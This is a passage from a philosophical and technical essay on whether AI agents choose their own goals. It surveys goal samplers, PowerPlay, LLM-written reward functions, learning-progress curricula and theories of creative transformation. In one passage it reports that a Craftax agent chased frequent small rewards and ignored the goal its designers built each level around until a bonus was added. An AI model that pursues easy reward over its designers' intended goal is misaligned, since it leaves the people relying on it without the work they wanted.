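Other goals violate some of the first four conditions. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use below a limit. Whether a high-energy trip is acceptable depends on how often the taxi makes such trips, so it cannot be determined by scoring a single history. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on averages can violate two of the standard conditions. Such goals also cannot be written as a program that scores one history at a time.

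The theorem applies whether the preferences are the agent's own or belong to a designer who wants the agent to act on them. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, so a proof that an agent's reward can express a goal cannot establish whose goal it is.

### The chance of finding a long program

A sampler has to produce a program before the agent can use it as a goal. The simplest general method is to give each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves its chance of being drawn. This method requires that no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights sum to no more than 1. The chance of drawing a particular 100-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. A sampler that drew a billion programs a second would take about 40 trillion years on average to produce it.

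A designer can steer an agent towards some goals, without excluding any, by choosing the basic commands of the language that goals are written in. Even a phrase as short as "stack blocks" takes up 96 bits in ordinary computer text, so a sampler that picks bits at random has a 2⁻⁹⁶ chance of producing it and in practice never will. If the designer adds an 8-bit command with the same meaning, the language can still express exactly the same goals, but the chance rises to 1 in 256 and the sampler will soon propose stacking.

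Limiting the agent to short histories makes every goal expressible but does not make the goals easy to reach. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no readings has 1,024 possible histories, and so 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of dividing them into successes and failures. A program can express any of these goals by listing the successes. But fewer than one in a thousand of the goals has a program under 1,014 bits long, because there are so few programs that short. Nearly all the goals have no pattern that would allow a description much shorter than a list.

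### PowerPlay

The system that comes closest to the idea of an agent with every computable goal at its disposal is PowerPlay. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, starts from the infinite set of all computable task descriptions. Each task includes a procedure for checking whether the agent has solved it. A search looks for a new task together with a change to the agent's problem solver, and accepts the first pair it finds that passes three tests:

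- The old solver cannot do the new task.
- The changed solver can.
- The changed solver can still do every earlier task.

At the start, copying an input to an output may count as a new task. Once the solver can copy any input, more copying tasks fail the first test, and the search has to find a different kind of task.

One version of PowerPlay weights search programs by 2 to the minus their length in bits and doubles its time limit until one succeeds. A program runs only when its share of the time is at least one step, so a 100-bit program cannot run until the limit reaches 2¹⁰⁰ steps. PowerPlay can reduce this delay by reusing code from earlier tasks and by giving more weight to programs similar to those that have already worked. The tasks it can reach therefore depend on both the programming language and the tasks it has already solved.

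PowerPlay takes whichever task is quickest to invent, solve and check. Schmidhuber lists this greedy choice as a drawback, because many easy tasks may keep the system from difficult ones for a while. Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), in *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, ran the method with a neural network that could in principle encode any program. The system kept adding skills and often reused parts of old ones. It also favoured tasks that required few changes to connections used by earlier skills, because such tasks were quicker to check.

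PowerPlay shows that being able to express any computable task settles little about which goals a system will pursue. Schmidhuber writes that if the tasks and solvers can be any programs, the system faces few limits beyond those of computation. Yet it would never choose a goal that took a long time to check while easier ones remained. The user may also restrict the set of tasks, for example to moving a robot arm to a target without bumping into anything. PowerPlay's goals are then much like those of the arm with the ball.

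### Generating games that people might invent

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) wanted a sampler that would find goals like the ones people invent. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects, and asked each to make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They kept 98 games after excluding duplicates, unclear games and some others.

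The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. A program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. It can express conditions over time, such as throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug. An interpreter runs the program on a record of someone playing and returns the score. The researchers extended the language when they found games it could not express, and left out two games that were too complex, one of which involved the experiment's controls.

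To generate new games, they needed a selection criterion. They described each program by 89 features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These covered things such as the program's size, whether it contained redundant conditions, whether its parts referred to one another, and whether any participant had ever done what it asked. A game's fitness is a weighted sum of its features:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting part of the program and generating a random replacement. Training adjusted the weights so that the 98 originals scored higher than the damaged copies.

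The search used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Its archive had 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game, such as one that combines a certain type of throwing with stacking.

1. The algorithm picks a game from the archive at random.
2. It alters the game, for example by regrowing part of the program or combining it with another game.
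3. It works out the new game's fitness and which cell it belongs in.
4. It stores the new game if that cell is empty or holds a less fit one.

The search began with random programs and no human games. It filled the archive, and half of the 2,000 games had a higher fitness than the median human game. The same number of programs drawn directly from the language's grammar filled few of the archive's cells and scored low. The language could express the same goals in both cases, so the difference came from how the programs were sampled.

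Only 47 of the cells corresponded to any human game. To assess the quality of the games in the other cells, the researchers asked 100 people to rate human games, generated games from the same cells as the human games, and generated games from cells with no human example. Each person rated nine games, without knowing where they came from, on seven scales, including how fun, creative and human-like they were.

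Raters did not clearly distinguish human games from generated games in the same cells. They found generated games from empty cells, those with no human games, harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. The estimated gap in human-likeness was 0.2 between human games and generated games in the same cells, and 1.4 between human games and games from empty cells. One game from an empty cell combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks, two tasks that had little to do with each other.

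The gap would probably have been wider if the researchers had kept the ten least fit games from the empty cells. The evidence for a close match elsewhere is also weaker than it looks, because raters often disagreed and the margin of error allows a difference in human-likeness of about 0.7 between human games and generated ones from the same cells.

Games with higher fitness scores tended to be rated less creative. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the most typical games get the highest scores. The fitness score, which was learned from human examples, made the sampler much better at finding sensible goals, but it worked best for goals similar to those examples.

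The system produced games and people read descriptions of them, but no agent adopted a goal. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that every goal has an obvious form as a program, and give the example of wanting to do well in school.

### Language models that write reward functions

Language models can write long programs that would take a length-weighted sampler trillions of years to find, because they have learned which programs people tend to write. In most work that uses them to write a reward function R, the person who sets the task still decides what R should reward. In Eureka, which *Weights or Skills?* (2026) calls the standard example, a language model is given a task description, writes a reward function in code and improves it after seeing how training went. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation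 Traces* (2026) does something similar for physical puzzles and pool, with goals such as potting a particular ball without touching a cushion.

OMNI-EPIC leaves that decision to the model too. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, describe a cycle that runs as follows.

1. A language model looks at tasks from an archive, some solved and some failed, and describes a new one in English.
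2. It writes Python code for a simulated world, a reward function and a separate test of success. If the code fails to run, it gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A model compares the task with similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task.
5. If the robot fails, the model may change the task and let it try again. The result goes into the archive either way.

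The robot could turn, jump, and move forwards or backwards. In one run, it learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. After the robot crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model combined them into a bridge with both. In a longer run without training, the model started from three task descriptions in which nothing moved, then generated tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers.

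OMNI-EPIC takes its criterion for what counts as interesting from *OMNI* (2023), which proposed using language models because they have learned from text what humans find interesting. When either the criterion or the archive was removed, OMNI-EPIC produced less varied tasks. The method greatly extends the sampler's reach, though Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that some tasks resemble ones in the model's training data.

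OMNI-EPIC writes tasks in Python, which can express any computation, so it could in principle create any task that a computer can simulate. But the researchers confined it to one physics simulator, and they say it does not yet achieve this. The code for a goal can also test for the wrong thing. In a study with 50 people, OMNI-EPIC's success tests agreed with human judgements 72.7% of the time.

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model chooses the tasks and a robot tries to carry them out, so it is also unclear which of them would be setting its own goals. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives both jobs to a single language model. The model invents puzzles that consist of a program, an input and an output, then tries to work out one of the three from the other two. The system checks the answer by running the program. After this training, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model improved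 by an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although none of the puzzles came from people.

The model can put almost any program into a puzzle, but the researchers chose the three forms the goal can take and wrote the reward for inventing puzzles. The reward is 0 if the model always or never solves the puzzle, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate. A puzzle solved in one of eight attempts gets 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight gets 0.125. This encourages the model to invent puzzles it can only just solve, whatever they are about.

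A more recent system shows that an agent may ignore a goal even after the sampler has produced it. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write practice levels for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The model can change the map and the rules of combat, but each level's goal combines achievements that the game already records. The levels are meant to make the agent better at the original game, where its average score was 17% higher than with the best alternative method.

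Craftax gives frequent small rewards for things like eating and collecting materials. Without an extra incentive, the agent pursued those rewards and ignored the goal the model had built the level around. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the total reward the agent had recently been getting per game.

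## Who decides the space, the schedule and the criterion

A yes-or-no answer to whether an agent sets its own goals hides the number of separate decisions involved. Besides learning how to act, Colas and colleagues list four things that a goal-generating agent could learn for itself:

- how to represent goals
- the support, or which representations count as valid goals
- how to sample a goal from the support
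- how to score success

The selection criterion is a fifth decision, because an agent can learn how to sample goals while the criterion stays fixed. A robot can notice that it is improving with a joystick and practise with it more, but its engineers chose improvement as the criterion. When Colas and colleagues classify existing systems, they record whether each one samples by novelty, learning progress or something else, but not who chose that criterion.

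The table covers six of the systems described so far. "Designer" means a person fixed the space, schedule or criterion before the run, "data" means a network learned it from examples, and "agent" means it depended on the agent's own successes, failures or decisions.

| System | Representation | Support | Sampling | Scoring | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using robots | Designer | Designer | Agent | Designer | Designer |
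| Skew-Fit | Data | Data | Data | Designer, data | Designer |
| DIAYN | Designer, data | Designer | Designer | Data | Designer |
| IMAGINE | Designer, data | Data, agent | Designer | Data | Designer |
| PowerPlay | Designer | Designer, agent | Agent | Agent | Designer |
| Island agents | Data | Agent | Agent | Agent | Data, agent |

Some of these entries are debatable. For example, Skew-Fit's images came from the robot's own attempts, so we could credit the agent with much of what the table credits to data. The last column varies least. Designers wrote the criterion even for PowerPlay, whose tasks can be any program. Only the island agents had no written rule for ranking goals, though their model's training had already given them inclinations.

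### Schedules for practice

Designers usually want an agent to become good at many things in the long run. A sampler cannot optimize that directly, so it uses a simpler measure that should produce the same result.

One such measure is intermediate difficulty. Colas and colleagues describe GoalGAN, which records how often the agent reaches each goal and trains a network to generate goals with middling success rates. Another method has several networks predict how well the agent will do, then picks the goals for which their predictions differ most. The predictions tend to be similar for goals that are very easy or far too hard. A variant of GoalGAN that samples all levels of difficulty evenly seems to be more stable and to do better on complex tasks, so goals of intermediate difficulty are not always the best ones to practise.

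Novelty-based samplers favour goals in parts of the space the agent has rarely visited. Skew-Fit aims for even coverage, while MEGA goes further and favours the rarest goals.

The third common measure is absolute learning progress:

LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|

Here C(g) is the agent's competence at goal g, usually its success rate. The absolute value makes the agent return to goals it is forgetting as well as goals it is learning. In the 1990s, researchers used learning progress to reward machines for improving their predictions, and from 2007 they also applied it to competence.

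Suppose a robot arm can practise pushing or stacking. Its success rate has risen from 40% to 70% at pushing, a gain of 0.3, and from 5% to 15% at stacking, a gain of 0.1. A sampler that chooses tasks in proportion to progress will pick pushing 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time and stacking 25%. Later, pushing improves only from 70% to 80%, while stacking goes from 15% to 45%. The gains have reversed, so under the same rule the arm now spends 75% of its attempts on stacking, without anyone telling it to switch.

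Small changes to the rule can matter a lot. DECSTR, a block-stacking agent, multiplies progress by the failure rate, so it favours goals it is still weak at. In the first period, this would give pushing a value of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and stacking 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, and the arm would divide its time almost equally between them. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring competence only after the agent has had a chance to adapt to each task. If an agent's first attempts never improved but it adapted faster and faster, only this measure would show its progress.

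### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

An agent can easily keep a record of its performance on two groups of goals, but it cannot keep testing itself on tens of thousands of goals. If it updates its record for a goal only when it practises that goal, it will miss improvements that come from practising other goals. Experts can group the goals in advance, but then people have set part of the schedule.

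*MAGELLAN* describes an agent that learns which goals resemble each other. A copy of the agent's language model predicts the chance of success at each goal. The system keeps older versions of this predictor and estimates learning progress as the difference between the old and new predictions. When the agent practises one goal, its predictions for similar goals change too. The agent samples goals in proportion to their estimated progress, but always picks some at random.

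The researchers tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world where the agent can pick up objects and grow plants and animals. Each goal pairs an instruction with a scene, and most of the roughly 20 million possible pairs are impossible to achieve. For example, the agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because the agent needs water to grow plants. Training used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and only about 25 involved growing carnivores.

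After 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert-defined goal groups that had reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. An agent that used these groups learned faster, but it had a big advantage because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one group, which it could quickly learn to avoid. On goals that the agents had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the method with expert-defined groups and 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

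MAGELLAN therefore lets the agent, instead of experts, decide which goals belong together, but people still wrote the instructions, the test of success and the rule that progress should guide practice. The researchers also tested MAGELLAN on an "evolving" goal space, which they changed themselves by replacing all the goals during training.

### When a language model does the choosing

If nobody writes a criterion, a language model's training can supply one. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, 175 people and five models from 2025 played a game in which they repeatedly chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. The people got no extra reward for learning recipes, but they explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the models either kept making one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly. Separate runs of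 the same model behaved similarly, which suggests that the preference came from training rather than from anything that happened during a run.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. A curious agent would predict how its environment will respond, choose actions that should improve its predictions, and keep what it learned. In an open-ended setting, it would also decide for itself what to predict. The island agent seems to have come close to this at least once, when it expected a throw made while falling to go lower and then tested this.

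Nachkov and colleagues, whose small model kept inventing textbook exercises, plan to train agents directly to choose suitable tasks. This may well produce better goals, but the designers would then decide what counts as suitable.

### Which decision matters most?

Scoring is the strongest candidate for what determines the content of a goal, since reversing the arm's scoring function reverses its goal. But a goal can be someone's own even if they didn't write its test of success. A woman who takes up chess because she loves it did not invent checkmate, but chess is still her goal because she has her own reason to prefer it. The prisoner who missed the farm also had a reason of his own, which the conditioned prisoner lacked. The criterion for choosing among goals therefore matters most in determining whose goal it is.

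Someone might object that learning progress is too neutral to matter this much. It would favour whichever activity the agent was getting better at, whether juggling, algebra or arson. What the agent pursues then depends mostly on its goal space and on what it can learn. The same criterion leads one agent to move joysticks and another to grow lions.

That is true of the goals' content, but even a neutral criterion limits the reasons an agent can have for keeping a goal. An agent that chooses goals only by learning progress cannot keep one on the grounds that the result matters to it. Once its success rate on a goal levels off, it stops choosing that goal.

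### Ends that lead to other ends

This makes the agent's goals look like only a means to learning. *Choosing Ends*, by the philosopher Schmidtz (2008), offers a way to test that. People pursue a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end for the sake of something else. Schmidtz adds the maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, which a person achieves by coming to have other ends.

His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She settles on surgery, which achieves her earlier end of finding a career. That end was her reason for choosing surgery, but it need not be her reason for pursuing it, since she may come to practise surgery for its own sake. Surgery still has a point once she no longer has to look for a career. If she had wanted only prestige, surgery would lose its point as soon as she stopped caring about prestige.

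"Maximize learning progress" resembles a maieutic end, because an agent can pursue it only by adopting other goals, but it differs from Kate's end. Kate achieves hers by settling on a career, and then she no longer has it. The arm gains nothing from adopting a target until it practises, and its rule applies again before every episode.

Schmidtz does think that one maieutic end, finding things to live for, can last a lifetime. This raises the worry that everything else a person pursues is only a means to that end. He replies that people become devoted to what they choose. If Kate's husband dies, she does not simply look for a replacement, as she would if he had only been a way of having somebody to live for.

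The arm fails this test. If its success at stacking levels off at 45%, its learning progress falls to zero and the sampler switches to pushing. The arm has no mechanism for keeping stacking as a goal, so across episodes its goals are instrumental. Colas and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that choosing a region of goals for its learning progress amounts to having the goal of learning about that region. They also imagine a future agent that learns about knitting so that it can knit a friend a pullover, in which case the learning would serve the goal.

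Within a single episode, the arm is a little more like Kate. Its policy responds to the target and the score, neither of which includes learning progress. If an engineer deleted the progress rule halfway through an attempt at a tower, the arm would keep building. As Schmidtz's distinction allows, the arm's reason for choosing the tower differs from its reason for pursuing it, but only until the episode ends.

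Learning progress would hardly explain some of what the island agents did. Cloos and colleagues describe one that noticed 25 blocks its earlier throws had scattered over a plain. The hourly reset was going to remove them, so the agent took a last walk among them, threw one into the sky and said goodbye. Training on human writing could produce the same behaviour, so this is not evidence of devotion, but it is hard to see what skill the walk was meant to improve.

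Schmidtz does not require people to choose all their ends. Most of us find that we want to survive and to be good at what we do. He compares these starting points to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. *Homo economicus*, the purely self-interested person of economic models, has no such history, because the theorist stipulates what it wants. The arm is more like *Homo economicus* than like Kate. Both the arm and Kate began with a standard they did not choose, but no goal the arm adopts can change its standard.

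### Where does the agent end?

So far, we have assumed that we know which parts of a system belong to the agent. Colas and colleagues make Agent57, the video game player, autotelic by counting its selecting mechanism as part of the agent. *Agent57* (2020) describes this mechanism as a bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which of several options gives the most reward. Each option combines an exploration rate with a discount factor, which sets the weight given to future rewards. The bandit picks an option at the start of each episode and learns from the game's score at the end.

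According to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to look at it. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer:

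- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, a program's random number generator can be inside or outside the agent.
- **Source of action.** Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model.
- **Goal.** We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C has the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C.
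- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

If they are right, Agent57 might count as choosing its goals in one frame and as receiving them in another, and no further fact would determine which frame is correct.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that we have to make them, and some frames could still be better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. By that standard, we have little reason to move a random target generator inside the arm's boundary, because doing so does not help us predict or explain anything the arm does.

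A boundary would also be less arbitrary if the system drew it for itself. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) discusses a definition on which an agent must be able to distinguish itself from its surroundings, but adds that agents can extend their thinking into the environment. For example, deleting one of the island agents' notes could remove a skill, so the notes seem to be as much a part of the agent as the language model is.

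It is less clear whether the program that tells the model to continue whenever it stops is part of the agent. Cloos and colleagues define the agent as the whole deployed system, which includes this program. On their definition, the agent keeps itself going for thirty hours. If only the model and its notes count as the agent, an outside program keeps restarting it. This narrower definition seems better for asking whether the agent would pursue its goals unprompted, because it separates the prompts from what responds to them.

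Asking who made each decision avoids some of this difficulty. Whether Agent57 does its own sampling depends on where we draw its boundary, but its criterion is the game's score, which neither the bandit nor the rest of the program chose. Changing how the game awards points would lead Agent57 to use different settings, whether or not we count the bandit as part of it.

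## Combining, exploring and transforming: three ways a goal can be new

We can know who made each decision about an agent's goals without knowing how new those goals can be. The arm can aim at a point it has never tried, but aiming to build a tower of blocks would be a bigger change from its earlier goals. The philosopher Margaret Boden explained differences like this for creative ideas, and her account applies fairly directly to goals.

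### New to whom, and in what way

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She calls an idea P-creative ("psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative ("historical") if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

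A robot arm can easily produce goals that are new in history. If it records targets to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre, the half cubic metre above its table contains 5 × 10¹⁷ possible targets, so almost any it picks at random will be one nobody has aimed at before. Hardly any of these would be surprising or worth having. The goal of building a tower would be new only to the arm, but it seems a greater change. Boden's account of how people come up with new ideas helps explain why.

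**Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when a cartoonist draws a newt-loving politician as a newt. The ideas need some intelligible link. Suppose an arm has separate goals for placing the ball and for stacking blocks. "Put the ball on top of a tower" combines them, and the link is that a ball can rest on a tower. A target that takes its left-right position from one old target and its height from another is a borderline case, because the parts are familiar but nothing links them, and a random draw could have produced the same point.

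**Exploratory creativity** finds new ideas within a conceptual space, which is a structured style of thought such as the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. Boden compares it to turning off a motorway and finding a village that was already on the map. The arm explores when it first aims at the far edge of the table. Shrinking the tolerance from 5 cm to 1 cm is harder to classify. The stricter goal was not in the old space, because the old scoring function counted a ball 4 cm away as a success, but the change is slight. Boden's own wording supports either exploration or transformation. A 1998 definition, which *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* (2025) quotes, lets exploration include "minimal 'tweaking' of fairly superficial constraints", but in 2004 she lists tweaking a style among the ways to make unthinkable thoughts possible.

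**Transformational creativity** changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Boden's favourite example is Kekulé, who proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when chemists allowed only chains. The arm would transform its goal space if it added the blocks' positions to its goal embedding, since it could then aim to build towers. Dropping height from the embedding would be a borderline case. A goal would then mean "anywhere above this spot", which no earlier goal meant, but every outcome that satisfied it would already have satisfied some earlier goal.

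Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, holds that AI can model all three. She had earlier said that programs can transform their own rules quite easily. The hard part, she said, is stating our values clearly enough for a program to judge the results. She describes programs that evolved coloured images, but a person still picked the best ones in each generation.

### Changing the rules as another kind of search

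Boden left it unclear what defines a conceptual space. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to make this precise in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), which divides a creative system into four main parts. The table applies them to a musician and to the arm.

| Part | Someone harmonizing in Bach's style | The arm |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | Everything conceivable | Every conceivable goal |
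| Space rules | What makes a piece a Bach-style chorale | Three coordinates for the ball and a 5 cm tolerance |
| Traversal rules | The musician's own technique | The goal sampler |
| Evaluation rules | What makes a chorale good | The selection criterion |

The space rules score every item in the universe from 0 to 1, and the conceptual space contains the items that score at least 0.5. An expert organist and a struggling student share the space rules for Bach chorales but have different traversal rules. The space can therefore contain items that a particular musician will never reach, just as a goal space can contain goals outside the agent's support.

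Transformation can change the rules that define the space, and so what is possible, or the rules for traversing it, and so what one creator can find. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) similarly argues that biases in a search can limit it as hard constraints do, and treats the difference between exploring and transforming as one of degree. For example, adding a short command for stacking to a goal language changes which goals a random sampler tends to produce, but not which goals the language can express.

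Wiggins points out that results alone will not separate exploration from transformation. A change to the space rules might add one dull item, while an explorer might find a brilliant one that everybody else had missed. He still thinks the distinction is worth keeping, and explains it as follows:

1. We can write the space rules and traversal rules in some language, which makes each set of rules a string of symbols.
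2. The strings in that language form a universe of their own.
3. Transforming a space means moving from one string in this universe to another.
4. A second language can state which strings are well-formed rules, how to build new ones from old ones, and which are better.
5. Those statements are themselves space rules, traversal rules and evaluation rules. Transformation is therefore exploration one level up, in a space whose items are sets of rules.

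At the upper level, a new set of rules is worth having if it leads to at least one new item that rates well under the original evaluation rules. Kekulé's ring meets this test because it explained the chemical data by standards that chemists already accepted.

### What this means for goals

Suppose an engineer lets the arm measure six things, the three coordinates of the ball and the three coordinates of one block, and lets it choose which ones to use in its goals. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible selections. An arm that starts with the ball's coordinates and later adds the block's has changed its goal space, but it has also picked one of the 64 selections the engineer made available. If Wiggins is right, "choosing within a space" and "changing the space" differ only in level, and the sceptic can restate premise 1 as a claim about the engineer's list of measurements.

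The sceptic cannot use this move everywhere, though. Wiggins's universe contains everything conceivable, so we can describe anything anyone does as selecting from it. We can say, for example, that Kekulé selected the ring from all conceivable molecules. But nobody had to specify that universe, and it did not restrict him, whereas the six measurements do restrict the arm. Since we can always describe a larger space, the sceptic has to find a real restriction at the upper level to defend premise 1.

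Graeme Ritchie's later version of the framework suits this purpose better. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) explains that Ritchie gives each system a sub-universe, the part of the universe it can access. For the arm, that would be the goals it can express with the six measurements an engineer chose for it.

Wiggins also thinks creators must in some sense be aware of their own rules to transform them, a condition most goal-generating agents would probably fail. He calls a lucky accident "serendipitous" instead. If a programming error put the block's coordinates into the arm's goals, the arm would have new goals but would not be transformational in his sense. HOLMES may not qualify either, because it splits its goal spaces by a fixed procedure and never evaluates whether to split them differently.

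### Doubts about spaces and levels

It can be hard to say which level a change belongs to, because the answer depends on what counts as an item in the conceptual space. Lahikainen and colleagues found eleven ways to apply the framework to reinforcement learning and examined three. If the items are states of the world, the space is the set of all states, which the agent cannot alter, so it can never transform the space. If the items are steps from one state to the next, and the space contains the steps that are likely enough under the agent's policy, then the same agent, behaving the same way, can transform the space by learning a new policy. They set aside a further option, in which the items are policies, partly because ordinary training would then resemble exploration at the upper level.

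Boden's claim that transformation produces the deepest creativity is also difficult to test while "conceptual space" and "transformation" are so loosely defined. Programmers can write creative programs without settling what these terms mean, but a sceptic has to settle them to judge whether an agent changed its conceptual space.

In *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, the philosopher Terry Dartnall (2005) doubts that every creative product belongs to a useful space. He takes Boden's spaces to consist of whatever a set of rules can build from basic elements. People who draw a face do not assemble it from stored curves, he argues, because the curve of a cheekbone does not exist apart from the cheekbone. *Hamlet* does belong to the space of English word sequences, but that does not explain why it is original. Similarly, the heart that one island agent built in memory of its lost ring would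 appear in a list of all possible block arrangements, but the list would not show what was new about wanting a memorial.

### Recent attempts to measure a transformation

Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, offer a way to compare small changes with large ones. They count goals among the products of science and describe a conceptual space as a network of constraints, in which some constraints narrow others. The arm's goals fit this description:

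- A goal concerns a single moment.
- It concerns positions at that moment.
- The position is the ball's.
- The ball must be within 5 cm of a point.

Each constraint depends on those above it. A constraint's "transformative potential" is the number of other constraints that depend on it, which here is 3, 2, 1 and 0 from top to bottom. Schapiro and colleagues prove that the highest potential always belongs to an axiom, a constraint that depends on no other. If a constraint depends on an axiom, everything that depends on that constraint also depends on the axiom. The axiom therefore has at least one more dependent, the constraint itself.

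This gives a sensible answer for the borderline case. Changing the tolerance has a potential of 0, while letting goals cover many moments, which tapping in waltz time requires, has a potential of 3. But these numbers depend on how we divide up the constraints. Merging the middle two constraints would lower the second potential from 3 to 2 without changing the arm. Schapiro and colleagues also measure only how much a change could disturb, not whether it would be an improvement.

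Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) also take a formal approach in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, comparing transformation to learning. In their example, a record shop customer names songs from a genre the shop assistant doesn't know, and the assistant keeps revising a set of rules for what belongs to it. They argue that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a transformation. A new song may fit the assistant's current rules without changing them, and an assistant who pays attention to repetition might revise the rules on hearing an old song again. Similarly, an agent could change its goal space after many attempts at a familiar goal.

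*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies Boden's third kind of creativity, transformation, to language models. The model first proposes new assumptions about a problem, then looks for a solution under them. The method keeps a change only if it preserves the task and its core difficulty and allows a different range of solutions. The model generates both the assumptions and the solutions, which fits Wiggins's view that the same operation occurs at two levels. But the task never changes, so the method transforms only the means available for reaching the goal.

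### First-order and second-order goal generation

Sigaud and colleagues draw a related distinction for agents that generate goals without end. In first-order generation, every goal comes from the same goal space. In second-order generation, one process keeps producing new goal spaces, and another produces goals within each space. They took the idea from the work on HOLMES.

First-order generation can go on forever and still be trivial. Sigaud and colleagues give two examples. An agent can aim to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, and so on. Or an agent with a maximum speed of 1 metre per second can aim for 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, getting ever closer to its maximum without reaching it. In both cases, a naive observer would have to call every goal new.

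Second-order generation requires more than Boden's transformation, which can happen just once. An arm that added the block's position to its goals and then never changed its goal space again would have transformed that space, but it would not keep generating new spaces. Sigaud and colleagues warn that second-order generation can be trivial too. A program could produce a goal space for arranging one block, then two, then three and so on, which amounts to counting with goal spaces instead of numbers. Under their definition, each goal space also comes from the set of all possible goal spaces, so in Wiggins's terms, second-order generation of goals is first-order generation of goal spaces.

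### Can an agent run out of new purposes?

In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent can run out of new purposes even if it keeps changing its purpose. They represent each purpose by the set of signals it makes relevant. A new purpose counts as an advance only if it makes at least one signal relevant that no earlier purpose did. If there are m signals, there can therefore be at most m advances.

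The arm's six measurements have 64 possible subsets, but the arm can make at most six advances. If its first goal already uses the ball's three coordinates, only three advances remain.

Even with an infinite supply of signals, an agent that builds all its purposes from a few basic ones using "and", "or" and "not" can expand the set of signals they cover only a limited number of times. Three basic purposes divide the signals into at most 2³ = 8 groups, because each signal is either relevant or irrelevant to each purpose. No combination of the three can separate two signals in the same group, so the covered set can grow at most eight times.

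The proof is sound, but it covers only one kind of novelty, in which a goal makes a signal relevant that no earlier goal did. "Keep the ball away from the corner" would not count as new after "keep the ball near the corner", because both make the same signals relevant. "Put the ball on the tower" would not count either for an arm that already had goals about the ball and goals about blocks, so combinational creativity never counts. The agent runs out of new subject matter, but it may still have endlessly many goals about the old subjects.

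Moving up a level does not remove the limit if that level is also finite. The 64 selections form 2⁶⁴ possible sets, or about 18 quintillion, and there are far more sets of those sets, but every level eventually runs out of new items. Hegelich and colleagues say that changing purposes this way in their own model moves the problem up one level without solving it.

They propose that the agent should extend the language in which it states its purposes. Their argument relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has some statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. The agent can adopt a stronger system that settles the statement, perhaps with new vocabulary for new purposes, but that system will leave another statement unsettled, so the agent can always extend its language again.

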